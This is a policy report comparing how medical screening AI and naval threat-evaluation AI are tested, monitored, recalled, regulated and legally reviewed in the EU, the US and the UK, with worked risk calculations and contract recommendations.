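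Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a change control plan. Among those with a plan for notifying users, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions and 33% used a message in the software. A radiologist who doesn't reread the instructions could easily miss a change announced only there.

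The researchers could not explain the low uptake. One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says that in the European Union, the cost of having updates reassessed often leads manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. This avoids faulty updates but leaves the model exposed to drift.

Listing future changes is even harder for a combat system, because the opponent chooses many of them. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a brief from an American think tank, proposes a faster route for routine updates, such as retraining on new data from the same operational domain. A new domain or a different model architecture would still require full requalification. The boundary could be hard to draw, because seemingly routine retraining to recognise a new kind of attack may also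 change how the model ranks airliners. The navy could check this overnight by running the retrained model on recorded airliner traffic, as long as the developers had never trained it on those recordings.

### Recalls and incident reports

In a device recall, a manufacturer corrects or removes a faulty product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of which involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. When the study ended in November 2024, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

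In that study, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern among 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled after a median of 458 days. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical study and 7.8% for those without one. But 29 of the 43 combined software with hardware, so some recalls may have been unrelated to AI. Only 2.1% of software-only products were recalled. The most commonly reported problems were in how people used the device, which testing a model on stored images would not reveal.

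Updates can prevent recalls, but they can also cause them. *Regulatory insights from 27 years of artificial intelligence* found that software changes contributed substantially to recalls of AI devices.

A low recall rate is also weak evidence of safety if few people are looking for faults. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' data, 22 appeared in neither the American database of adverse events nor the safety notices of 18 European countries. *AEGIS* explains that the American database cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because this is not a reportable event. In the screening example, each of the 18 additional missed cancers would look like an ordinary miss.

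*From Bench to Bedside* reports that the FDA, in draft guidance from 2025, said manufacturers should have a plan for monitoring performance after release. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding by Dolin and colleagues that only about 9% of healthcare AI models with FDA approval included such a plan. The share of devices that anyone monitors is uncertain, because some hospitals may monitor products whose manufacturers don't, and some manufacturers may not carry out their plans.

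### Switching the system off

A screening programme should decide before launch who can suspend the software, and on what evidence. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends a surveillance plan that states what staff will measure, how often, and what they will do when a result crosses a threshold. It suggests routine monthly reviews, with closer monitoring after significant updates.

The simplest fallback is a second human reader. NHS programmes would have to keep this option anyway, because the software cannot process some images. In the example above, replacing the software with a second reader would add about 720 readings a week, or six hours' work at half a minute each. A programme can manage this if it still employs enough readers, but not if it cut their posts when it introduced the software.

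Clinics can also correct some earlier mistakes. If a fault began two months ago, radiologists could reread about 6,000 stored examinations and call back any women who needed further tests.

Suspending the software can also do harm if it was finding cancers that radiologists would miss. A yearly check with a 5% false alarm rate has about a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm in ten years. A sensible first response to an alarm would be to bring back the second reader and keep the software running without showing its results to radiologists, so that investigators keep getting data.

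A warship under attack would switch to a reduced mode rather than shut the whole system down. The air defence officer needs to be able to turn off only the AI threat ranking, while conventional tracking and the ship's close-range guns keep working. There would be no time to ask the supplier or headquarters for permission, so the navy could agree the grounds in advance, for example that the software has ranked two known friendly aircraft as top threats within an hour. The display should then clearly show which functions are off, because an officer who wrongly believes the software is still monitoring for missiles is worse off than one who never had it.

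Both fallbacks depend on people who can still do the work unaided. Radiologists would get some practice from the random sample they read without scores. In a ship's drills, an instructor could disable the software without warning halfway through a simulated attack and time how long the crew takes to identify each aircraft.

### What the contract gives the buyer

A hospital or navy can do little to monitor, update or withdraw a system if the supplier controls the logs and updates. CSIS says the British Ministry of Defence's standard contract conditions for intellectual property were written for patents, designs and technical documents, not for training data, model parameters or configuration files. JSP 936 requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate", but CSIS finds that this requirement has not yet become specific contract terms.

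Its recommendations include depositing the model and its training data with a neutral third party, in case the supplier fails or refuses access. Contracts would also set aside money for monitoring and retraining, require notice before a supplier withdraws or materially changes a service, and name the person who decides when to retrain. These proposals have not been tested in practice. CSIS recognises that some small companies depend on keeping their intellectual property, so strict terms could drive away useful suppliers. A copy of the model would also have limited use if a navy had nobody able to retrain and retest it.

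Hospitals need many of the same terms.

| What the contract provides | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Logs of inputs, scores and versions in a usable format | The buyer cannot measure performance or investigate an accident |
| Notice of each update, and a right to delay or reverse it | The alarm threshold may be wrong before anyone has checked it |
| Money for monitoring | Staff stop monitoring when budgets are tight |
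| Notice before the supplier ends the service | The buyer has no time to recruit readers or retrain a crew |
| Reports of faults found by other customers | Each buyer has to discover the same fault |

Pooling results could make a large difference. Ten programmes like the one in the example, all using the same version, could together collect as many cases in about five weeks of screening as one collects in a year, although they would still have to wait for the interval cancers. Allied navies that share a combat system could also pool their false alarms and failed tests, but each would have to reveal something about what its ships fail to recognise.

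## Regulation of AI in healthcare

Suppose a company has trained software to score mammograms and wants hospitals to use it in place of the second of two radiologists, as Vara's product may now be used in Europe. Regulators in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom would all start from that intended use, but they differ in who checks the evidence, how strong it has to be and what the company must do after the sale.

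| | European Union | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned during design | Risk management, a quality system and a clinical evaluation; AI Act duties from August 2028 | A quality system with design controls; an earlier device for comparison | Risk management; a clinical safety case for the NHS |
| Checked before sale | An independent body reviews the quality system and technical file | The FDA reviews the comparison and the performance tests | A British certificate or an EU one |
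| Owed afterwards | Surveillance, yearly safety reports and incident reports | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Surveillance and incident reports |

### The European Union's two laws

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs a diagnosis in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Colbert and colleagues list Vara's product as class IIb. A missed cancer can be fatal, so the classification evidently involves some judgment about how directly the software contributes to the harm.

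For these classes, the manufacturer must hire a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority to assess products. The notified body examines how the company designs and tests its software, and whether the clinical evidence supports the intended use. The regulation does not require a trial for class IIb software, so a company can rely on stored images if the notified body finds them sufficient. After the sale, the manufacturer must collect data on performance, update a safety report every year and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. It must also report any statistically significant rise in less serious incidents, which could help expose drift if someone counts the missed cancers.

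The AI Act of 2024, which excludes purely military systems, treats an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. Much of what the Act requires overlaps with medical device law.

| AI Act duty | What device law already covers | What the AI Act adds for screening software |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Risks to health and safety | Risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination between groups of women |
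| Data quality | Clinical evidence about the finished device | Training and test data that represent the women and hospitals it is meant for |
| Records | A technical file | Automatic logs of the system's operation |
| Human oversight | Reducing user error | Ways for radiologists to understand its limits, resist automation bias and override it |
| Accuracy | Reliable performance and basic IT security | Accuracy figures in the instructions; protection against data poisoning and adversarial inputs |

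Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, says that one integrated assessment will cover both laws, so the company would not need two certificates. The association's members may need a new designation under the AI Act before they can carry out this assessment.

Hospitals will also have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the software and keep its logs for a period suited to its purpose, which must be at least six months. For breast screening, a suitable period is at least the two or three years until the next invitation. A hospital that kept logs for only six months would have no logs to show an investigator if a woman were diagnosed with cancer 14 months after an all-clear.

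### Dates and scope after the 2026 changes

The high-risk duties were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 August 2028. It came into force in July 2026 and attributes the delay to late technical standards and to many national authorities not being ready.

The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a product's safety component, so software that only adds convenience or efficiency will usually fall outside the high-risk rules. This might exempt a scheduling function in an X-ray machine, but not our company's product, which is itself a medical device.

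The Omnibus gives machinery makers a larger concession by moving the AI requirements for their products into machinery law. According to MedTech Europe, an industry association, the European Parliament wanted to do the same for medical devices, but the Council, which represents national governments, insisted that the AI Act and device law both apply. The compromise lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equal protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. A company designing a device now therefore doesn't know exactly which rules it will face, though the duties on training data and logging look least likely to be removed because device law has no close equivalent.

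A manufacturer that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties, unless it significantly changes the design. The 2024 Act also set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which might include some public hospitals. The exemption spares manufacturers from redesigning old products, but a company that retrains its model for new scanners may have to meet the full requirements, while a competitor that leaves an ageing model alone does not. Device law still applies to both, and hospitals can refuse to buy the older model, but the exemption discourages manufacturers from updating software that is liable to drift.

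Another change should make it easier to check whether software works equally well for different ethnic groups, which neither the Swedish nor the German screening study could show. EU privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. Under the Omnibus, manufacturers and hospitals may exceptionally use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data would do, and must delete them afterwards. Hospitals don't have to use the data this way. The Omnibus also softens the duty to train staff. Organisations must help employees understand AI but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

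These rules may change again before they apply. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law that would limit the AI Act's application to medical devices. The Council of the European Union's progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), says that several governments support a single framework, while some want stronger powers to set AI requirements within it. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the Parliament would vote on the revision in December. The revision could matter less in practice than the dispute suggests. Team-NB points out that the same requirements would have reappeared in device law if the Omnibus had moved medical devices out of the AI Act's main regime.

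### Clearance by similarity in the United States

The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Most class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need no review before sale. Class II devices usually need clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Class III devices, such as replacement heart valves, need premarket approval, which requires much stronger evidence of safety and effectiveness. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can instead take the De Novo route and then serve as the comparison for later products. IDx-DR, the eye-screening system, took this route in 2018.

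Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms started in class III in 1998, but the FDA moved it to class II in 2020. Our company could therefore seek clearance by naming an earlier product with the same intended use. It would have to show that any technical differences raise no different questions of safety, and that its software is at least as safe and effective as the earlier product. Since American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, the company would probably present its product as an aid to that radiologist. Software that declared mammograms normal without a radiologist would have a new intended use, and the company might find no earlier device to compare it with.

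Comparing each new device with an earlier one can gradually lower standards. Suppose the first product detects 88% of cancers, and reviewers accept each later one if it appears no more than two percentage points worse than the one before. The fourth product could detect only 82%, although no single comparison looked alarming. The FDA's rules for software that detects and assesses suspicious areas partly guard against this. They require performance tests, including a study of radiologists where appropriate, and enough cases from important patient groups and types of equipment to estimate the results for each. A product that made radiologists perform worse should fail, however its predecessor performed. But such studies usually rely on selected stored images, and computer-aided detection had also looked good on images of that kind.

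The FDA's most complete advice on planning an AI device is a 67-page draft from January 2025. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, explains that the draft covers a product's whole life cycle and addresses risks, data and the user interface. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists what the agency hopes to see, including validation on representative populations, early attention to bias and monitoring for drift.

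The FDA has not made the final version of its lifecycle guidance a priority. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* lists it among the documents the agency would publish "as resources permit", not among those it intended to publish that year. It was still a draft in May 2026, according to Chen (2026) in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*. Even a final version would be advice rather than law. By May 2026 the FDA had already finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans, so American manufacturers had settled advice on how to change an AI product but not on how to design one. Brown and Szewczyk say the guidance on change control plans covers clearance, De Novo and premarket approval.

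### The United Kingdom and its National Commission

Great Britain bases its device law on older EU directives and also accepts products certified under the current EU regulation, while Northern Ireland follows EU rules. Our company could therefore sell its software to British hospitals with its European certificate. It would also have to meet the stricter British rules on post-market surveillance that took effect in June 2025. NHS standards in England require a clinical safety case from the manufacturer and another from the hospital that installs the software. Meeting these requirements would not allow a hospital to drop a reader from the national screening programme, which is waiting for the results of the EDITH trial.

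The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in the UK, set up a commission to advise on new rules for AI. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) appeared on 10 September, and groups its recommendations under three aims:

- proportionate regulation throughout a product's life
- responsibility and safe management across the whole health system
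- trust, transparency and predictability

The out-of-date alarm threshold in the NHS trial of Google's software illustrates the case for the first two. A check before sale could not have caught the problem, because the images changed later. Neither the manufacturer nor the hospital could easily have caught it alone, since the manufacturer understands the threshold but the hospital knows when a scanner has been upgraded. Regulation that covers both would have to set out who must inform whom and who must then act.

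The commission's two leaders, a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, say that every recommendation should be judged by its effect on everyone rather than on the majority. Reporting only an average sensitivity would not meet this standard, nor would a trial that failed to record ethnicity. The commission can only advise, so the standard will matter only if the MHRA turns it into something manufacturers have to measure.

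The commission gathered public views through surveys, organised discussions and a call for evidence. It found little disagreement over whether the health service should use AI. People were both enthusiastic and worried. They wanted faster and more personal services, but also human oversight, clear accountability and some assurance that the benefits would be shared fairly. One wish was for "AI to do what AI is good at", leaving people to do the rest.

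The Health Foundation, a British charity, found similarly mixed views in 2024, with just over half of the public and about three-quarters of NHS staff supporting the use of AI in patient care. The charity's *The AI revolution is inherently human* (2026) looked at what the public considers important in regulating medical AI, and argued that regulation should be as human as the technology's effects. Public support of this kind is a reason to listen to patients when setting requirements, but it can't show whether a particular product deserves their trust.

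### Whether to demand more evidence before sale

Some critics of the present rules think that approving products based on stored images lets weak ones through. They can point to computer-aided detection and the higher recall rates among American devices without clinical validation.

Others think that heavy early requirements keep useful tools from patients. The European Association for Nuclear Medicine (EANM, 2026) supports strong regulation but calls certification "overly complex, time-consuming and expensive", particularly for software and for devices that hospitals develop themselves. The Council's progress report acknowledges that shortages and withdrawals of critical devices followed the current EU rules. This is serious evidence that strict rules can reduce access, although it concerns devices of every kind, and withdrawing an established device does more immediate harm than delaying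 a new one. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), new rules on how notified bodies quote prices and meet deadlines will apply to contracts signed from late February 2027. The notified bodies doubt that they have the staff to comply.

We can compare the two kinds of harm with a calculation. Suppose a programme screens 500,000 women a year. Compared with the present arrangement, a good product would find one more cancer per 1,000 women, or 500 more a year, and a bad one would find 500 fewer a year. It takes a two-year trial to distinguish them reliably.

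- If the product is good, waiting for the trial means that 1,000 cancers are found later than they could have been.
- If it is bad and nobody notices for six years, skipping the trial means 3,000 missed cancers.

Let q be the chance that the product is bad. The trial is worthwhile when

3,000 × q > 1,000 × (1 − q), or q > 25%.

If good monitoring would expose a bad product after two years instead of six, skipping the trial would lead to only 1,000 missed cancers, and q would have to exceed 50%. Even two years is optimistic for discovering missed cancers, and the calculation leaves out overdiagnosis and the women who benefit during the trial. But it shows that the right amount of evidence before sale depends on how quickly a programme would discover a mistake afterwards.

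A regulator can therefore reasonably relax checks before sale if it strengthens surveillance afterwards, or the reverse, but relaxing both is harder to defend. According to the Council of the European Union, several governments raised this concern about the Commission's revision because it would simplify both. The Commission published an estimate of the savings but no full impact assessment, arguing that the law's main features would stay the same.

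In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* (April 2026), the industry association MedTech Europe warned that simplification could remove AI-specific duties altogether. It argued for putting them into device law, where specialised notified bodies would check them. A single set of rules would benefit its members, but it would also help notified bodies work out which law governs a training dataset.

RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use. He thinks these models should be regulated, but not in the same way as commercial devices. The proposal has some merit because a hospital that builds its own model has the data to monitor it and the people to correct it. But the hospital would also be evaluating its own work, so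 the new rules would need to give an outsider access to the results.

### Legal but not necessarily trustworthy

Colbert and colleagues argue that a system can comply with the law without being trustworthy. Besides Vara's software, they examined Limbic Access, a chatbot that collects information from people seeking therapy through the NHS and is certified as a class IIa device in the UK. Observational studies linked the chatbot to a 179% increase in completed referrals among nonbinary users and a 29% increase among ethnic minority users. But the company has not published what data it trained the system on, and there is no formal fairness audit. For both products, much of the evidence came from the developers.

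Vara and Limbic Access don't quite support the conclusion about the AI Act, because the Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to Vara, and Limbic Access operates outside the EU. Both examples do show gaps in medical device law. Some of those gaps may close in 2028, when manufacturers will have to document how well their data represent patients.

The AI Act will leave other gaps. It requires organisations to tell people when high-risk AI helps make decisions about them, but only for a separate list of uses that doesn't include breast screening. It also doesn't oblige manufacturers to publish separate results for each group of patients, so a radiologist may still be unable to find out how the software performs in women like the patient being screened. Colbert and colleagues recommend that Germany require hospitals to tell patients about AI and let them opt out where feasible. They also want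 a public register of the AI systems and versions hospitals use, with links to the evidence.

Their most promising recommendation is to make public funding depend on better evidence. To qualify, a developer would have to register its study before collecting data, describe the patients in its datasets and publish an independent analysis of fairness. Payment can strongly influence which tools are adopted, as computer-aided detection showed when it spread after Medicare paid more for it. If a health insurer had first asked for good evidence that the software found more cancers, it could have saved much of the money without any change in the law.

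## Military AI policy and weapons law

A navy normally decides for itself whether a warship's threat evaluation software is safe enough, and no outside regulator has to approve it before the crew uses it. A company selling breast screening software, by contrast, must satisfy a notified body or the FDA. International law limits what the navy may do with its software, but governments mostly judge their own compliance.

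### Why ministries approve their own systems

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, the EU treaties leave national security to member states, and international law is the more suitable framework for military operations. Because the exclusion covers only exclusive use, a screening product that civilian hospitals buy stays within the Act even if a naval hospital also buys it. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence.

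Secrecy is another obstacle, because an outside regulator would need to know what a ship's sensors and software fail to recognise. Britain partly addressed this problem for aircraft after the Nimrod review by setting up a Military Aviation Authority, which is separate from the commands that fly the aircraft but belongs to the same ministry. There is no equivalent for AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2025 progress report, *Laying the Groundwork*, describes an ethics panel that includes outside critics and has met ten times since 2021. The panel comments on policies and case studies but does not approve systems.

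### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers usually begin with bans on particular weapons, such as chemical weapons. They then ask whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that its users can't direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects. The protocol doesn't say who should do the review, and states rarely publish the results. The United States is not a party to the protocol but has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s.

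Threat evaluation software fits poorly into a weapons review because it doesn't fire anything. A review of the ship's missile alone would test whether the missile hits what the crew aims at, and the result would stay the same when AI began to influence the choice of target. A useful review would have to cover the software and the missile together. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to weapon as a weapon system in its own right.

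Reviewers also have no legal limit to compare an error rate with, because no treaty sets how often software may mistake an airliner for an attacker before the weapon becomes indiscriminate. In practice they can compare the software with trained crews and approve it on conditions, such as that the crew turns off automatic firing near airline routes.

Retraining can make such a review out of date. As shown earlier, a navy that sees 300 airliners a day needs about 100 days to record the 30,000 tracks that would support a limit of 1 error in 10,000. If developers release a new version every month, three more will have appeared before the first test ends. Replaying stored recordings is much quicker. Britain's JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new behaviour after retraining.

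*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) examines how AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves, undermine assumptions behind ordinary testing, including repeatable behaviour, stable objectives and evidence that stays current. One of its remedies is a bounded mission envelope, which is similar to an operational design domain for a whole task.

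A practical approach for any retrained system is to agree in advance which changes will reopen the review, much as the FDA does with predetermined change control plans. American policy already requires the department to repeat its senior review of an autonomous weapon if changes to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures fundamentally alter the risks. Someone still has to decide whether a change is fundamental, and the people who want the update may not be the best judges.

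### Approval levels in JSP 936

JSP 936 covers nearly every kind of British defence AI, from personnel software to weapons. At the start of a project, the team assesses its ethical risks against the Ministry of Defence's five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The team repeats the assessment if material changes affect the risk. It combines the likelihood and impact of harm into a rating, which determines who must approve the project.

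| Remaining ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, a very senior civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves large investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible, such as the Royal Navy, which may delegate the decision |

The rating uses residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. They may work less well than that. In the earlier example, an officer who caught nine of every ten errors reduced the rate of airliners wrongly treated as the top threat from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. If automation bias means the officer catches only half, the rate is 1 in 2,000, five times higher. A team that overestimated the safeguard could therefore send the project to an approver who is too junior. For projects with significant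 ethical risk, the Ministry of Defence's directive recommends, but does not require, an ethics manager and independent ethics assurance.

Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who makes sure it has suitable people and procedures. When a system passes from developers to the fleet, the receiving organisation's RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using it. The same officer must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy, which matters to a navy that buys American equipment. Every year, the organisation's board sends the second permanent secretary a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

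Australia assigns responsibility more narrowly. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Australian policy requires an identifiable accountable officer for each AI-enabled function and does not let that accountability pass to a technology. This would make it easier for an inquiry to find the person accountable, but it could produce more of the "moral crumple zones" described earlier.

If severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or there is a catastrophic risk, the directive also requires the ministry's staff to stop development or use "in a safe manner" until they can manage the risk. On a warship under attack, that would presumably mean switching to the reduced mode. This duty is stronger than a recommendation to monitor, but the staff who must obey it also decide whether its conditions have been met.

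### Putting the directive into practice

By October 2025, 17 defence organisations had appointed a RAISO, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The UK Ministry of Defence nevertheless called its implementation "formative". In their statements, all the RAISOs identified a shortage of suitably qualified people as the biggest problem. RAISOs don't test or certify systems themselves, so they depend on the experts who are in short supply.

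The progress report also says that governance matches the level of AI activity, but this is hard to check because the report doesn't say how many projects received each risk rating, or whether the ministry refused or halted any. Outsiders can't apply the ratings themselves either. *Supporting Resources*, which accompanies a set of cards for discussing AI ethics, says that the second part of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the general public.

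*AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) identifies eight areas in which the directive's requirements are difficult to apply. One is deciding whether the evidence and argument for a system are adequate. The directive requires confidence to match the reliance that people place on the system, but deliberately provides no scale, so a team with 3,000 successful tests has to decide whether that is enough. Cockburn and Farrow studied the directive's text rather than a sample of projects, so their work shows where difficulties are likely but not how often they occur.

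The Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, published in 2026, should help with some of this. Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence* that it includes templates for model cards, which are short records of a model's purpose, performance and weaknesses. System cards do the same for the wider system and its surroundings. The handbook also sets out what evidence teams should gather at each stage and whom they should consult when they find a problem. Its section on law, ethics and governance was still unfinished when Whittaker wrote, although teams need that advice at the start of a project.

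### American policy

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve every shot.

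Senior officials must approve most such weapons twice, before formal development and before use. The first review comes early enough to change the design. However, supervised systems are exempt if they defend a crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for its crew to handle. Threat evaluation software that leaves the choice of target to an officer would usually fall outside the definition. The systems in this report's naval example could therefore avoid the strictest review, but would still need legal review and testing. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) notes that commanders and operators must also use these weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

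In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by early September, followed by yearly reviews. No new version appears to be public, and *Law at the Speed of AI* still cited the 2023 text in November. Some of the argument is about the directive's definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would update the existing ones, while CSIS wants them to cover software that links sensors to weapons.

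A separate manual, issued in December 2024, governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in which typical users try the equipment in realistic conditions. A Pentagon test office outside the development programmes oversees this testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, leaving fewer people to check that programmes follow the rules. Rules can also be too vague to apply. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), an assessment of American software acquisition policy, rates coverage of an issue as only partial if general guidance exists but lacks the detail teams need to manage the risk consistently.

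The department's AI strategy of January 2026 puts speed first. Hegseth told staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully follow its users' intentions. Under the strategy, officials should remove obstacles in processes that include testing and certification. It also redefines responsible AI to emphasise lawful use and models free of ideological influence. The presidential memorandum in June was more balanced, at least on paper. It called for rapid adoption but also for reliable, controllable systems, and asked for standard test methods within 120 days. Congress may add its own requirements. A Senate panel approved a set in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

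### Proposals from Europe and the Global Commission

Two reports from 2025 recommend planning for trustworthiness from the start, but they are for different readers. The European Defence Agency's white paper is mainly for engineers and the officials who buy equipment, and covers data, testing, standards and human factors. It could save allies some work, because if the Dutch and German navies tested software in the same way, each could use more of the other's results.

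"Responsible by Design", from the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is aimed more at governments. It calls for early attention to law and ethics, and for the decision to use nuclear weapons to remain under human control. The second recommendation would limit what states may do with AI, whereas the European paper mostly explains how to build it well.

Neither report is binding or creates a body that could refuse a weapon. Support is limited even for voluntary commitments. At an international summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

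### Whether early assurance slows armed forces down

People who worry about delay point out that an enemy won't wait for a safety argument. The UK government's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) says that AI models' capabilities double every four months. At that rate, a system that took a year to approve would be three doublings behind. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the American counter-drone task force as saying that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Ships and bases without a working defence against drones are in danger now, so delay can lead to deaths as well as financial costs.

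Others argue that early assurance speeds adoption. Kapusta and colleagues agree that American forces need AI faster, but blame slow adoption partly on uncertainty about testing, assurance and requirements. The British ministry says that JSP 936 has given project teams more confidence and made its expectations clearer to industry. Neither gives figures for how long projects took with and without early assurance, and the ministry is assessing its own policy.

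I think the answer depends largely on whether the test data and the testers are ready before a project needs them. Britain aims to sign contracts within three months under its fast route for buying commercial technology. Our navy would need longer than that to record its 30,000 airliners, so testing from scratch would either delay the contract or come after it. A navy that already had the recordings could test several competing products in days. The ministry's AI Model Arena, a platform for evaluating suppliers' models, is a step in this direction. The UK government (2025) aimed to have it running by March 2026.

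The shortage of experts is harder to solve. If ten projects need the same two specialists, each new requirement, even a sensible one, lengthens the queue. This is a good reason for specialists to work on weapons and threat evaluation before office software, as the British approval levels should encourage, but a weaker reason to skip testing, because faults such as Patriot's poor identification equipment have led to deaths in service.

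### Limits that AI suppliers set

Armed forces increasingly use general-purpose models whose makers restrict what customers may do with them. The best-known dispute began when the US defence department asked suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which already supplied the department, refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The department said that it had no plans for either use, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the department could carry out.

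In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different interim decisions that spring. OpenAI signed an agreement with the department that it said preserved similar limits.

The June memorandum covers more than this dispute. The White House wants contracts or other means to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change a system that American forces depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

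Part of this is good safety practice, because a warship's crew should never discover during an attack that a supplier has switched off the ship's software, and a navy can't rely on old test results if the supplier changes the model without notice. JSP 936 also warns that export controls could stop Britain from maintaining or modifying foreign AI. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* uses a fictional case to show how ordinary commercial terms can come under strain when supplier limits conflict with fast procurement and military need.

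A supplier may set two kinds of limit on the use of its model. The first concerns performance, such as when nobody has tested the model for choosing targets or when it performs badly with missing radar data. This is like the intended use of a medical device, and a navy that overrides it needs its own evidence. The second is moral, and a supplier may object to a use even if the model would do it well. Elected governments have a stronger claim to decide that question, but a company is also entitled to refuse work it considers wrong. The navy and the supplier need to settle both kinds of limit before they sign the contract. The navy also has to test whether the model itself refuses certain requests, because an unexpected refusal would be another fault for the crew to deal with.

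### Whether "responsible" AI restrains weapons or legitimises them

Critics of responsible military AI say that it replaces the question of whether to build a weapon with the question of how to build it. JSP 936 gives them some support. It accepts that a concept might be impossible to deliver ethically, but considers it much more likely that a team could do so by following the directive. It also declines to list unacceptable systems, on the grounds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does.

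A legal review may do little to restrain new weapons, as the history of laser weapons shows. In 1988 a US Army review concluded that it would be lawful to use lasers against soldiers, even though this could blind them. In 1995 governments agreed a treaty that banned weapons designed to blind. The reviewers had applied the law as they understood it, and changing the law took a political decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for new rules of this kind, including bans on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't adequately predict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for researchers to help negotiate such limits. Its concerns include an American plan to connect nuclear command with a wider network that uses AI to interpret information.

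Supporters reply that armed forces will use AI anyway, and that a treaty may take years and leave out the states that matter most. Meanwhile, a rule requiring tests of how software handles airliners could save passengers' lives. Testing rules are compatible with a treaty banning some weapons, because the weapons still allowed would need testing.

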